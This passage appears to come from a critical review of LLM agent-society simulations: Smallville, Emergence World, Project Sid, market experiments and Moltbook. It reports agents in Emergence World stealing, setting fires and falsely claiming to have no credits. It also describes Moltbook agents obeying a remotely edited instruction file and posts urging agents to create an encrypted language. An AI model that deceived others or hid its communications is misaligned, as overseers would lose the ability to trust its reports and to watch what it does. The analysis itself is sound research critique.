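In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, to test whether news of a disease would make the agents less sociable. They simulated 13 February as before and split the simulation into two copies at 11:59 p.m. In one copy, the agents read a newspaper article about a deadly swine flu epidemic before bed, reflected on it and planned the next day. In the other, they went straight to planning. The team ran the experiment three times, and in the first run they added a third copy with an article about type 2 diabetes, which is not contagious.

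| 14 February | No article | Swine flu article | Diabetes article (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at the café between 5 and 7 p.m. | 7.33 | 1.33 | 7 |
| Minutes per agent in the café, bar, park and shops | 113 | 30 | 98 |
| Conversations in the whole town | 143 | 74 | 148 |
| Agents who knew of the party at 4:55 p.m. | 12.7 | 10.7 | 13 |

The first two columns give averages over three runs. News of the party spread almost as far in the town with the flu as in the town without it, so most of the missing guests knew about the party but did something else. One paragraph of text in the agents' memories was enough to keep them away. In the first run, for example, Maria had planned to go, but she stayed at home to study physics after reading the article.

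The agents in the infected town had all read the same article, and each could decide to stay in without knowing what the others would do. The article aligned their behaviour without any coordination, like the bus timetable in the earlier example, though a visitor might conclude that the town had adopted a public health policy. The control group received no article, so some of the difference could come from reading and reflecting on any bad news. The diabetes result makes this unlikely, though it comes from one run, in which Isabella kept the party and planned to use it to raise awareness of diabetes.

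In the first of the three flu runs, Isabella held the party and one guest came. In the other two, with the same article, she postponed it. Her plan for the 14th in the third run included telling regular customers in person. When Eddy Lin called in at about 2:30 p.m., she explained why, and he asked her to let him know if there was a new date. The outcome varied between runs, but each time it followed from one agent's decision.

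In the original software, the model answered yes or no when asked whether two agents should start a conversation. Choi and colleagues found that its answer depended too much on small changes in wording, so they had it give a score from 0 to 10 instead, which the software turned into a probability. They also found that when the model made a mistake in its output, the software often fell back on a fixed action, such as a visit to the park, which an observer might well have attributed to the agent's character.

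On the five questions, the Smallville party fairly clearly shows coordination around one agent's seeded goal. Isabella's aim, the people she met and each guest's plan for the day are enough to predict it. Assuming that the town wanted a party doesn't improve the prediction, and would suggest more than five guests from a population of 25. The party did depend on interaction, since the guests learned of it in conversation. The epidemic was a serious disturbance, and whether the party went ahead depended on its host. A group that wanted the event for its own sake would have had a reason to correct for this by finding another host or meeting in the park, but Eddy waited to hear from Isabella. The goal came from a designer. The party also recurred, taking place in all three runs without an article, on a different model from the original.

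### Ten residents, three credits each

Life was harder for the agents in Emergence World than for those in Smallville. Emergence AI built a town of more than 40 places with real New York weather and news, and gave each of its ten characters a profession. The software tracked each agent's energy, which fell constantly, and Emergence AI warned the agents in the system prompt that they would die if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements at a place called the Victory Arch, where the others voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask for a gift or steal. Stealing was by far the quickest way to gain credits, because a thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits.

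Theft and arson were among the roughly 120 tools available to every agent. Emergence AI says it included them to create moral dilemmas, and it told the agents they were illegal. But other wording made the prohibition less clear. Agents had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching, kissing and hugging among the ways to restore it, then added that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool told the model to use it only if its character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model playing a character could read this as a cue to commit arson when it suits the role.

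The town began with a constitution of five articles. Agents could amend it if 70 per cent of them agreed, and voting was a civic duty. Standing in the community depended on contributions that others could verify, and credits were meant to reward impact. Agents could change their identity but stayed responsible for their past actions. Violence and theft were banned only in the prompt and the tool descriptions, not in the constitution. Another language-model agent, invisible to the residents, carried out whatever the town hall passed.

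Emergence AI ran this town with ten agents on each of four models, and once more with a mixture of all four. The crime totals below come from its blog post, and the numbers of survivors and new articles come from its paper.

| Model | Alive at the end, out of 10 | Recorded crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
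| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | Many, only just over half in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (dead within about 4 days) | 183 | Few, most in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |

These figures come from one representative run per model, and the company doesn't report how many other runs it did or the range of their results. It makes no statistical claims about which model is better. It chose cheap versions of most of the models, and its Grok agents used a variant without a reasoning step.

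"Crime" here means a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Lying doesn't count, although the rules also prohibited deception. The company counts totals rather than rates, so a world that ends early has less time to accumulate crimes. Grok's agents committed roughly 45 crimes a day, about the same as Gemini's, but Grok's world died out after 180 crimes, while Gemini's survived and reached 683. As a share of all actions, crimes were slightly more common in Gemini's world, at 5.3 per cent against 4.6 per cent in Grok's. Grok's total and its extinction were in the headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*.

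The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper reports 237, including an act of intimidation, which is not on the paper's own list of crimes. The paper also gives two different counts of the fires set by the agent Flora, 28 and 56. These discrepancies don't change the order of the worlds, but they are a reason not to rely on any exact figure.

The Claude world had no crime, but it had the most confirmed deceptions of the five worlds, with 18. Emergence AI had a language model flag possible deceptions in each world and checked the flags against the record of credits. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down, while it still had some. The count overstates how often this happened, because one plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases. The company estimates that all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

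### What 332 votes can show

The Claude world's legislature is the strongest candidate in either town for a group with goals of its own. Ten agents kept it running for 15 days and wrote 32 new articles. However, the approval rate in its votes was 98 per cent. On Emergence AI's own scorecard, 55 to 85 per cent is healthy and anything higher is rubber-stamping.

The voting procedure partly explains this. A proposal passed as soon as seven of the ten agents supported it, and the proposer counted as one of the seven, so six more votes in favour were enough. Up to three opponents could have arrived too late to be counted. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average, which fits a count that usually stopped at six. With 98 per cent of votes in favour, only about seven votes were cast against proposals in the whole run, and defeating a single proposal took four.

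Turnout was also seeded, because the constitution made voting a duty, but agreement was not. The prompt told agents to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything, yet the agents in the Claude world voted for nearly everything. This suggests that the model tends to agree, perhaps out of the same politeness that kept Isabella from turning down a Shakespeare reading. Alternatively, the agents may have discussed proposals beforehand and submitted only those that would pass, as many human committees do. A researcher could test these explanations by showing each proposal to ten agents who have no contact with each other, and its opposite to ten more. If both pass, the agents have a habit of agreeing. The company has not reported such a test.

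When votes are nearly unanimous, a group mind also adds little to the explanation. In Pettit's example of the bridge, the village's decision differs from most members' opinion only because the members disagree on the reasons. Where everyone agrees, the members' separate votes are enough to predict the outcome. The Claude agents would provide better evidence of a group mind if, for example, they voted down a proposal they liked because it contradicted an earlier law.

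Much of the laws' content could also have been predicted from the agents' role descriptions or the original constitution. On the first day, the agents passed Flora's proposal to tax inactive agents. Her role description, written by the company, instructs her to push for taxes and penalties and states that the economy should punish inaction. Anchor proposed that all public research claims be testable, and the original constitution already required a repeatable demonstration before any discovery could be recognised. Later articles dealt with wagers, and the agent Kade's role is to make public bets.

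All five worlds had the same role descriptions, so these can't explain why only some of the worlds passed such laws. Grok's agents turned their roles into violence. Anchor's role was to manufacture conflict and treat complacency as the enemy. When Blackbox punched him in the first hours, Anchor hit back and announced that he would "punch the complacency out". Within about an hour, Flora accused Anchor of dodging taxes and stole his credits. The agents' themes came from the prompts, but the model largely determined whether they pursued them through legislation or violence.

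Emergence AI's description of its repeated runs suggests that the repetition comes from a habit of the model. Nobody disturbed the Claude world, for example by removing its most active legislator, so there is no evidence on whether its agents would correct for a disturbance. The 32 articles are also weak evidence, because Emergence AI counts how many the agents passed and notes that whether they obeyed them is a separate matter.

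### Claude agents among other models

In the mixed world, Claude powered two agents, Kade and Lovely, and the other eight ran on Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves adopted intimidation and theft in this world, and calls this change normative drift. In its view, an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbours.

The evidence for this is three actions by Kade, out of 8,168 by the two Claude agents. By day 10, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice. Kade's counterpart in the Claude world committed no offences in 1,826 actions, but at Kade's rate in the mixed world, one would expect only about 1.3, so a count of zero for this one character is unremarkable. The nine other Claude agents in the Claude world also committed no offences, which makes a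 real difference between the worlds more likely.

Even a real difference between the two worlds wouldn't necessarily be drift, because nobody in the Claude world burned down anyone's house. A model with the same dispositions in both worlds could ignore peaceful neighbours and retaliate against arsonists. Stronger evidence that Kade took over the norms of his surroundings would be if he started stealing from agents who had done nothing to him. A useful test would put Claude agents in a world where all the other agents also run on Claude and scripted fires destroy their homes. If they retaliate there too, the cause is provocation, and the company of other models has little to do with it.

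The change in the Grok agents is much larger and received less attention. Their rate of offences fell from 4.6 per cent in the all-Grok world to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Emergence AI attributes this to the influence of more peaceful neighbours. Another explanation is that the two groups had different roles. The 4.6 per cent is an average over all ten characters, including the quarrelsome Anchor, whereas in the mixed world Grok played only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. The company argues that behaviour follows the model and not the role, since Kade offended far more often on Grok than on Claude. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8 per cent for Flora, 3.1 for Mira and 0.6 for Anchor, so something other than the model must account for the differences between them.

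Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's count, so the apparent crime wave was mostly the conduct of two agents. Knowing those two agents predicts the offences better than a goal attributed to the town. The mixed world does pass the interaction test, because its agents clearly responded to each other. Kade's thefts, for example, cannot be understood without Flora's fires. But two agents in a feud also interact, and they need not share any goal.

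The company's most quoted story concerns the same pair. According to Emergence AI, after a breakdown in governance and in relationships, Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal and described it in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company doesn't say which world this happened in, and every world had a Mira and a Flora. If the episode comes from the run the company published, it probably happened in the mixed world, where both characters ran on Gemini. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini worlds, so no one was removed there, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. Grok's agents died within about four days, but the company lists the episode among behaviours that surfaced only after weeks.

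The mixed world also had the closest thing in either town to a group trying to keep itself going. After most of the agents had died, the survivors proposed creating a new one named Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared in the list of residents. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, passing a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's archives, and Kade and Lovely published a letter to the newcomer. The effort looks like a response to the deaths, since earlier attempts to recruit agents had failed in the same world and the two worlds that kept all their agents never tried.

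The way the episode ended is evidence against a collective goal. If the agents had wanted another member, they would have checked for one in the list of residents, which was in every agent's prompt. They would also have had reason to find out why no one had come. Instead, Emergence AI found a later statement that treated Lux as real, and classified it as misinformation. The agents seem to have been continuing a story about a new arrival, with protocols and a letter, more than pursuing the arrival itself.

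Lovely and Kade also produced what the company calls a self-organised research programme. On day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions for later checking, and cited earlier papers from the town, including one of Kade's. Lovely also built a five-column monument to the dead. Much of this was in their instructions. The prompt describes science as the town's richest calling, Kade's role is to publish every result and bet on predictions, and Lovely's is to preserve the town's history and create rituals. The citations, however, arose between the two agents and suggest that they had at least begun to build on each other's work. It would have been interesting to see whether either carried on the series after losing the other.

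### Names that bring a purpose with them

When observers call the Claude world a democracy, they are partly repeating the designers' vocabulary. An agent votes by calling a function named `vote_on_proposal` in a place named Town Hall, and the result goes into a file named the Constitution. If the log described the same vote as "raises counter by one", observers would have less reason to think of citizens. The names also affect the agents, because models have learned from many human texts that people with a constitution propose amendments, make speeches and appeal to the founders. The vocabulary can therefore produce the behaviour and lead observers to think it was spontaneous.

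Emergence World also has tools for flirting and kissing, and a list of 20 labels that agents can attach to a relationship, including "romantic partner". The prompt urges agents to hug, kiss and flirt on the grounds that physical gestures are more memorable than words. A couple in either town may therefore be two agents following a suggestion. Saying that they "fell in love" assumes a motive and suggests that they will later be loyal or jealous, but nobody has tested either.

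The company's summary labels for its worlds have the same problem. "Stable deliberative governance", its label for the Claude world, requires frequent votes, few offences and a surviving population. It doesn't require deliberation, and the company's own scorecard puts the same votes in the rubber-stamp range. "Dysfunction without governance", the label for the GPT-5-mini world, requires an intact population, but all ten agents were dead within a week. By the company's definition, that world collapsed, as did the mixed world, where fewer than half survived. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a feature in an Indian science magazine, describes the result in all five worlds as chaos, including the one where ten agents passed 32 articles and no agent physically attacked another.

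Renaming the town's institutions while keeping every rule the same would test how much the civic language affects the agents' behavior. The town hall could become Room 4, the constitution a shared text file, and the vote a request for approval. If Claude's agents still wrote 32 additions to the file in 15 days, the civic language would have made little difference, whereas a large drop would mean that it accounted for much of their political activity.

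## Minecraft villages and simulated economies

The residents of Emergence World earned credits by winning votes, so they never had to make anything to sell. In game worlds and simulated markets, agents produce and trade goods, and researchers can count the results. The best-known example is *Project Sid*, Altera's report from autumn 2024. Its agents lived in Minecraft, where players dig up materials and turn them into tools and buildings. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, but accounts of AI societies still rely on the report.

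### How Project Sid's agents worked

The researchers wanted agents that could talk and act at the same time, which is hard because two separate calls to a language model easily contradict each other. In their example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. One call generates her reply, "Sure thing!", while another has her go exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

Their design, called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules side by side, including memory, speech, goal generation and social awareness. All of them read from and write to a common store. The cognitive controller, the module behind the information bottleneck, sends its decisions to the others, so that Abby's speech follows from her decisions. The researchers could also switch off single modules and compare the results, which makes Project Sid more informative than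 a simulated town that researchers only observed.

The paper's three main demonstrations are a division of labour, a tax reform, and the spread of topics and a religion. Its appendix includes many of the prompts, so readers can separate what the designers wrote from what the agents added.

| Demonstration | What the designers wrote | What the agents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour (30 agents, 20 minutes) | One goal and one personality for everybody, the locations of farmland, ore, pasture and forest, and a prompt asking each agent for a sub-goal | The choice of jobs, and actions that fitted them |
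| Tax reform (29 agents, 20 minutes) | A 20 per cent tax, the voting procedure, an election manager, and three influencers with target rates | Opinions on the law, votes and payments |
| Topics (500 agents, two and a half hours) | Six towns and a generated personality for each agent | Subjects to talk about |
| Religion (the same 500 agents) | A ready-made faith and 20 priests eager to spread it | Repeating the faith's vocabulary and carrying it to other towns |

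### Thirty villagers with one goal

In the labour experiment, every agent had the goal of surviving and building an efficient village together. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the software showed an agent what the others were doing and asked it for a sub-goal that served the village goal. Afterwards, GPT-4o read these sub-goals five at a time and assigned each agent a role, such as farmer, miner, guard or blacksmith. Huxiu counts 15 roles. Most agents kept their roles for long stretches, and their actions matched those roles. For example, farmers gathered seeds and artists picked flowers.

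The researchers then removed the social awareness module, so that agents could no longer work out what the others were doing. The agents' roles became more alike and stopped lasting. An agent that had meant to farm might soon start mining instead. Specialisation in these villages therefore depended on the agents observing one another. The researchers ran each condition three times.

Specialization alone doesn't show that a village had the collective goal of producing specialists. If 30 agents choose one after another among five jobs, and each picks the job with the fewest workers so far, the village ends up with six agents in every job, although none of them has a plan for the village. People who care only about their own income also spread out across trades, since a crowded trade pays badly. If the agents can't see each other and all think that farming matters most, the village ends up with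 30 farmers.

The prompt also helped roles last by telling agents to "keep the same subgoal" unless they had none or had already achieved it. If the agents without the social module got the same instruction, it can't be the whole explanation, because their roles kept changing. Another line forbade agents to choose to be builders, but the analysis of actions includes builders, who crafted fences. Either some agents ignored the instruction, or GPT-4o labelled agents as builders when their sub-goals were about something else. The researchers note that some sets of sub-goals fit more than one role.

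The designers gave the village its goal, and the mix of jobs changed with it. When they replaced "efficient" with a military or an artistic aim, scouts and strategists appeared in the military villages, and curators and collectors in the artistic ones. The designers measured only how varied the roles were and whether the agents' actions matched them. They did not test whether specialisation helped the village, for instance by comparing how much food it had with and without specialists.

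A collective goal would be easiest to see when something went wrong. The researchers could have removed all the farmers after ten minutes to see whether a few miners took up farming. Nobody tried this, but Altera's blog post *What is Project Sid?* gives some reason to doubt that they would have. In one scenario, a queen delegated tasks such as making an iron pickaxe to managers, who passed them on to workers. When communication failed at a single agent, the group moved further and further from what the company calls "the original collective goal". A group firmly committed to that goal would have noticed that there was no pickaxe and asked again.

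### A tax reform

The tax experiment had 25 taxpayers, three influencers, and an election manager who stayed in a remote spot. At first, the law required everyone to put 20 per cent of their belongings into a community chest. Five times in the first ten minutes, the agents received a signal to pay within 20 seconds. Meanwhile, the software collected their opinions of the constitution, the election manager turned these into amendments, and the taxpayers voted on them. All agents received the amended constitution at the ten-minute mark, and five more rounds of tax followed.

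Before the reform, the agents paid about 20 per cent in tax on average, although the simulation had no police. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new law lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and payments fell to 9 per cent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The researchers ran each version four times.

The village's new tax rate can be traced to the description of Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, which says that he finds 20 per cent incredibly high and thinks the rate "should be around 5-10%". His pro-tax counterpart, Lira, wants at least 25 per cent. The voting prompt may also have contributed, since it instructed agents to look at the proposals "and vote for them" before giving them the options yes, no and abstain.

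The most useful runs were the controls, in which the researchers froze the constitution so that comments and votes had no effect. Payments then stayed the same whichever influencers were present, so the influencers had changed what people paid by changing the law, not simply by talking their neighbours out of paying. The agents therefore acted differently when the charter's contents were different, which was never tested with the Claude world's 32 articles. But each taxpayer received the text and could obey it alone, so the 25 agents would produce the same payments whether or not the village as a whole cared about its chest. The guard came a little closer to looking after the common property. In several runs he chose to stand by the chests between tax seasons, though a guard's persona makes that an obvious thing to do.

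### Topics, and a religion with twenty priests

All the results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents. The researchers also tried more than 1,000, but this overloaded the game server and agents occasionally stopped responding.

About 33 agents started in each of six towns, and the rest in the countryside. The researchers used a language model to summarise the agents' goals into a list of common topics, then tracked these topics through the run. Agents in Woodhaven often talked about the environment, while those in Clearwater preferred pranks. Agents in the countryside produced fewer topics per head than those in towns. The researchers conclude that topics need a certain density of contact to spread, which is plausible. However, with only one run and about 33 generated personalities per town, the difference between Woodhaven and Clearwater could also come from a few Clearwater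 agents whose personalities inclined them to pranks. The list also mixes different kinds of topic, including an "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which the summary describes as an error pattern, and two entries about pasta.

The designers made 20 agents in the town of Meadowbrook priests of Pastafarianism, a real parody religion also called the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and gave them the goal of converting as many people as possible. The designers counted any agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Indirect converts could become direct ones, but converts were never downgraded or removed from the count. Even an agent who said it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster would therefore have counted permanently as a direct convert. The total could never fall, and it was still rising after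 two hours.

The record of who first heard the religious vocabulary from whom is better evidence. Priests and converts carried it to other towns, much as Isabella's invitation spread through Smallville. The spread was therefore emergent, though the goal behind it was seeded. Removing the priests halfway and watching whether anyone else kept preaching would have shown more clearly whether the converts had adopted the priests' aim.

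### How much weight Project Sid can bear

OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* repeats the popular account, in which the agents voted on tax reforms and spread a religion after a nudge from a prompt, "with no further inputs from their human creators". That nudge included a tax rate, a timetable for the vote and a clergy, though the quoted claim may be strictly true of the time after the start.

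The paper credits only members of the company's own team with experiments or writing, and that team designed the agents, ran them and chose how to score them. The company also had something to sell. It describes its mission as building "digital humans", and in August 2025 Prosus (2025), an investor, announced that it had led a funding round of 30 million dollars in the firm, by then renamed Fundamental Research Labs. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *Fundamental Research Labs Announces $33M Series A Led by Prosus Ventures*, the firm's products include a personal assistant and an agent that works on spreadsheets. This is a reason to rely on the printed prompts and the comparisons with modules switched off, and to give little weight to the word "civilization", though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

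The paper acknowledges limitations that its title does not suggest. It says that the agents lack robust drives such as survival, curiosity and community, and that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing.

No outside team seems to have repeated the village experiments. Two later studies of other systems differ on whether agents settle into stable roles. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a division of labour that formed without central coordination and soon stopped changing. Its measure of the division's stability levelled off at 0.972 when the agents had equal skills and at 0.985 when their skills complemented each other. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found that agents invented new roles for every task, and eight agents produced 5,006 different role names. Stable jobs may therefore depend on recurring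 work, such as growing the food a village needs every day. Agents given a series of unrelated tasks have little reason to keep the same role.

### How a price can settle without anyone aiming at it

Markets are the classic example of order that nobody intends. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) simulates a market with four buyers, who value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once. At a price of 60, three buyers want the good but only two sellers will sell, so the buyer who is left out offers more. At 80, three sellers compete for two buyers, and one of them cuts the price. The number of buyers matches the number of sellers only between 65 and 70, where three of each trade and nobody left out can offer a better price. The traders reach this range by pursuing their own interests, and none of them needs to know that it exists.

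Sellers pursuing a collective goal would push the price away from this level. If they agreed to charge 90 and let only the two cheapest suppliers sell, they would make 60 + 45 = 105 in total, compared with 37 + 22 + 2 = 61 at a price of 67. This plan fails under competition because the seller with a cost of 65 can offer the good at 89 and earn 24. An orderly market price is therefore, if anything, a sign that the sellers are not acting as a group.

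*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents find such a price by repeating an experiment with human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded for five rounds in a double auction, where both sides post offers and can accept each other's at any time. Each agent was told only its own limit and instructed to maximise profit. In theory, the price should settle at 2.00 dollars, with six trades a round. Three models each ran the market ten times. The last column of the table gives the typical distance of prices from 2.00 dollars, as a percentage.

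| Round 5 | Trades | Average price | Spread of prices around 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1 |

Only the smallest model showed the steady narrowing that Smith saw, and it captured 91 per cent of the possible gains from trade in the last round. GPT-5.4 captured 67 per cent. Its agents, each protecting its own profit, outbid each other by a cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close almost completely, so many rounds ended before they could trade.

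*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compared language-model bidders in an electricity market with random bidders and with a simple learning rule. When all agents used the same kind of language model, sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no trader gains by changing its own bid alone. These high prices do not by themselves show that the sellers formed a cartel. Struski and colleagues point out that high prices are evidence of collusion only if agents that don't collude would have reached the competitive price, and their non-colluding agents often did not. Sellers that use the same kind of model may instead share a tendency to ask for high prices. Unlike people who share a fishery, these traders also have no common resource to preserve.

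The trading rules alone can change the outcome substantially. In tests with four different models, Chupilkin kept the eight traders and their instructions the same and varied only the way they traded. The traders realised 88.6 per cent of the possible gains when they submitted sealed bids and a program matched them, but 56.4 per cent when the software paired them at random to bargain. Buyers got 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. A reader who saw only one of these last two markets might attribute the split to the agents' generosity or harshness toward buyers rather than to the rules.

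Stable prices can come from inaction. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents into a model of a tourist district in Nepal with 762 businesses. When they raised the flow of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages hardly moved, and agents changed the price of only 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu items. The agents had a tool for setting prices, but in a typical run they used it about 18 times in some 28,000 actions, so almost all prices stayed where the designers had set them.

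### Loans, promises and an elected boss

Markets with assigned buyers and sellers can't show whether agents would start trading on their own. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) let groups of six identical agents work, vote, send messages and transfer energy, with no instructions on how to deal with each other. Agents lost energy every day and with every call to the model, and dropped out permanently when they had no energy left. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and three puzzles became available each day. The main comparison used 12 of these simulated worlds, six running on GPT models and six on DeepSeek, and another 12 tested particular explanations.

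In a preliminary world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and held elections but never gave each other energy. Once work was available, they made 86 transfers in 12 worlds, some of them loans. Of the 86 transfers, 34 went to agents who did not have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to cover it. Agents in two worlds made no transfers.

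The agents' behavior in elections depended on what the winner could do. All the worlds used the same campaign and voting procedures, but the elected agent assigned the puzzles in half of them and a random draw did in the other half. Where the winner assigned the puzzles, candidates made ten promises of work and kept four, and agents traded a vote for access to a puzzle three times. Neither happened in the other worlds. Winners who assigned the puzzles also took a larger share of the work than winners in the other worlds, but fewer days passed with nobody assigned.

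Further runs changed one thing at a time. Deleting the instruction to survive made little difference to the support that low-energy agents received, and replacing political words with neutral symbols didn't stop the contests for office. But when agents still had an energy score and no longer needed it to stay in the game, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds, while promises and contested elections continued. These runs are a fairer test of the effect of civic vocabulary than anything in Emergence World, and they suggest that agents respond more to what an office or resource lets them do than to its name.

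The rescues are the closest any of these economies comes to a group maintaining itself, but each needed only one donor, and agents low on energy could ask for help. A donor may have wanted a loan repaid or a vote, or may have had the same helpful habit that filled Isabella's diary in Smallville. The agents in the main comparison survived an average of 11 of the 25 days. Groups that aimed to keep their members alive would probably have pooled energy early or sent work to whoever needed it most. A better experiment would silence the most generous agent and check whether others took over the rescues.

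### Five questions for villages and markets

We don't need a group goal to predict what the agents do in any of these cases. The village jobs can be predicted from a shared prompt and what each agent sees of its neighbours, the tax payments from the text of the law, and the market trades from private limits and the trading rules. A group goal is hardest to rule out in Zhang and Shang's worlds, because nobody has predicted their loans and rescues in any detail from the agents' separate aims.

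The cases show interaction most clearly. The agents' jobs became alike without interaction, and prices cannot form without trading partners. The Nepalese district is a partial exception. Between 94 and 97 per cent of invitations to talk failed there, and deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any outcome, so the agents probably had not built up an arrangement among themselves.

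No one tested whether the simulated villages or markets would correct course when pushed away from a collective goal. The simulation of a Nepalese district did introduce a disturbance, by giving 20 agents an extra 5,000 rupees each, but the town barely reacted. The recipients still held 96.7 per cent of the money 311 simulated hours later.

Designers gave the villages their aims and the traders their wish for profit. Only Zhang and Shang removed the wording that set such goals to see what remained. What was left came from the rules of the world and presumably from the models' training, which nobody varied except by using two families of models.

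The findings differ most in how often they have been repeated. The religion finding comes from one run, and the jobs finding from three runs of each condition by the company that made the agents. More than one group has tested the double auction. Struski and colleagues cite an earlier attempt by Jia and Yuan in 2024, with other models and a looser trading rule, in which prices did not converge either. Regmi and colleagues, who also work for a company, accepted 91 runs and compared two models from the same starting points. Changing the model shifted every outcome they measured, in the same direction in all nine matched pairs, so the economy probably depended more on the model's habits than on anything its hundred residents worked out together. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, adds that much of the work on agents in markets uses only two agents and a fixed protocol,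 which leaves little room for a group to form goals.

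## Moltbook and the question of who was posting

Project Sid's prompts are published, so anyone can check which of the villagers' aims came from the designers. On Moltbook, thousands of owners wrote the prompts and few published them, and in its first days the site could not distinguish agents from people. Yet the best-known stories about agent societies, which describe a religion, a private language and manifestos against humanity, come from Moltbook. We need to know who was posting before we can ask whether any of these was a group's project.

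### How the site worked

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. Officially, people could only read it. Schlicht said he had left all the coding to an AI. According to Li, more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day.

Most agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on the owner's computer and connects a language model to tools and messaging services. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joined. The owner had it read Moltbook's file skill.md, which contained instructions to add an entry to its list of recurring tasks. From then on, whenever 30 minutes had passed, the agent fetched another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's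 server and followed its steps.

Because the agents fetched the file afresh each time, Moltbook's operators could change what every agent did by editing it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the instructions in 41 archived copies from the site's first 40 days. New hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. After the operators redesigned the checklist at the start of March, posts per day fell by half.

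The files also included the statement that "communities need participation to thrive" and three suggested topics for posts: something the agent had helped its human with that day, a tricky problem it needed advice on, and the life of an AI agent. An agent that posted about its own existence may have been following the platform's suggestion rather than a persona or messages from its owner.

### An open database and 17,000 owners

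Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's public code contained a key that let anyone read and change everything in its database. The database held the login tokens of all 1.5 million registered agents, so outsiders could post under any agent's name. Wiz also rewrote an existing post to prove that it could. Wiz first contacted Schlicht's team late on 31 January, and the team closed the last gap about three hours later. Wiz doesn't report finding forged posts. But most of the posts that made Moltbook famous date from before the repair, when an agent's name on a post didn't prove that the agent had written it. People could also post in an agent's place without the key, because the site accepted posts through a simple web request and never checked whether a model had written them.

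The 17,000 owners in the database had an average of 88 agents each. Li separately counted 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X, almost a third of which had no followers. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That description could fit very different amounts of human control. One person could not type posts for 88 agents every half hour, so the high ratio suggests scripts and shared prompts, with one person's idea appearing under dozens of names. The figure of 1.5 million is also a poor guide to who was active, since anyone could register accounts in a loop. Li found 55,932 accounts that posted or commented in the first fortnight.

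### Sorting accounts by the gaps between posts

Screenshots of Moltbook posts spread across social media. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" and noted that its agents were discussing how to speak privately. One widely shared post urged other agents to create their own encrypted language. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and concluded that nobody could reliably tell which were written by people and which by agents.

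Li's study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to do this with the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasons, whereas a person who tells an agent to post does so whenever it suits them. To measure evenness, Li uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

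If an account's gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours, they don't vary and the coefficient of variation is 0. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4. The deviations from it are −3, −3, −3 and 9, their squares average 27, and the standard deviation is about 5.2. Dividing that by the average gives a coefficient of about 1.3.

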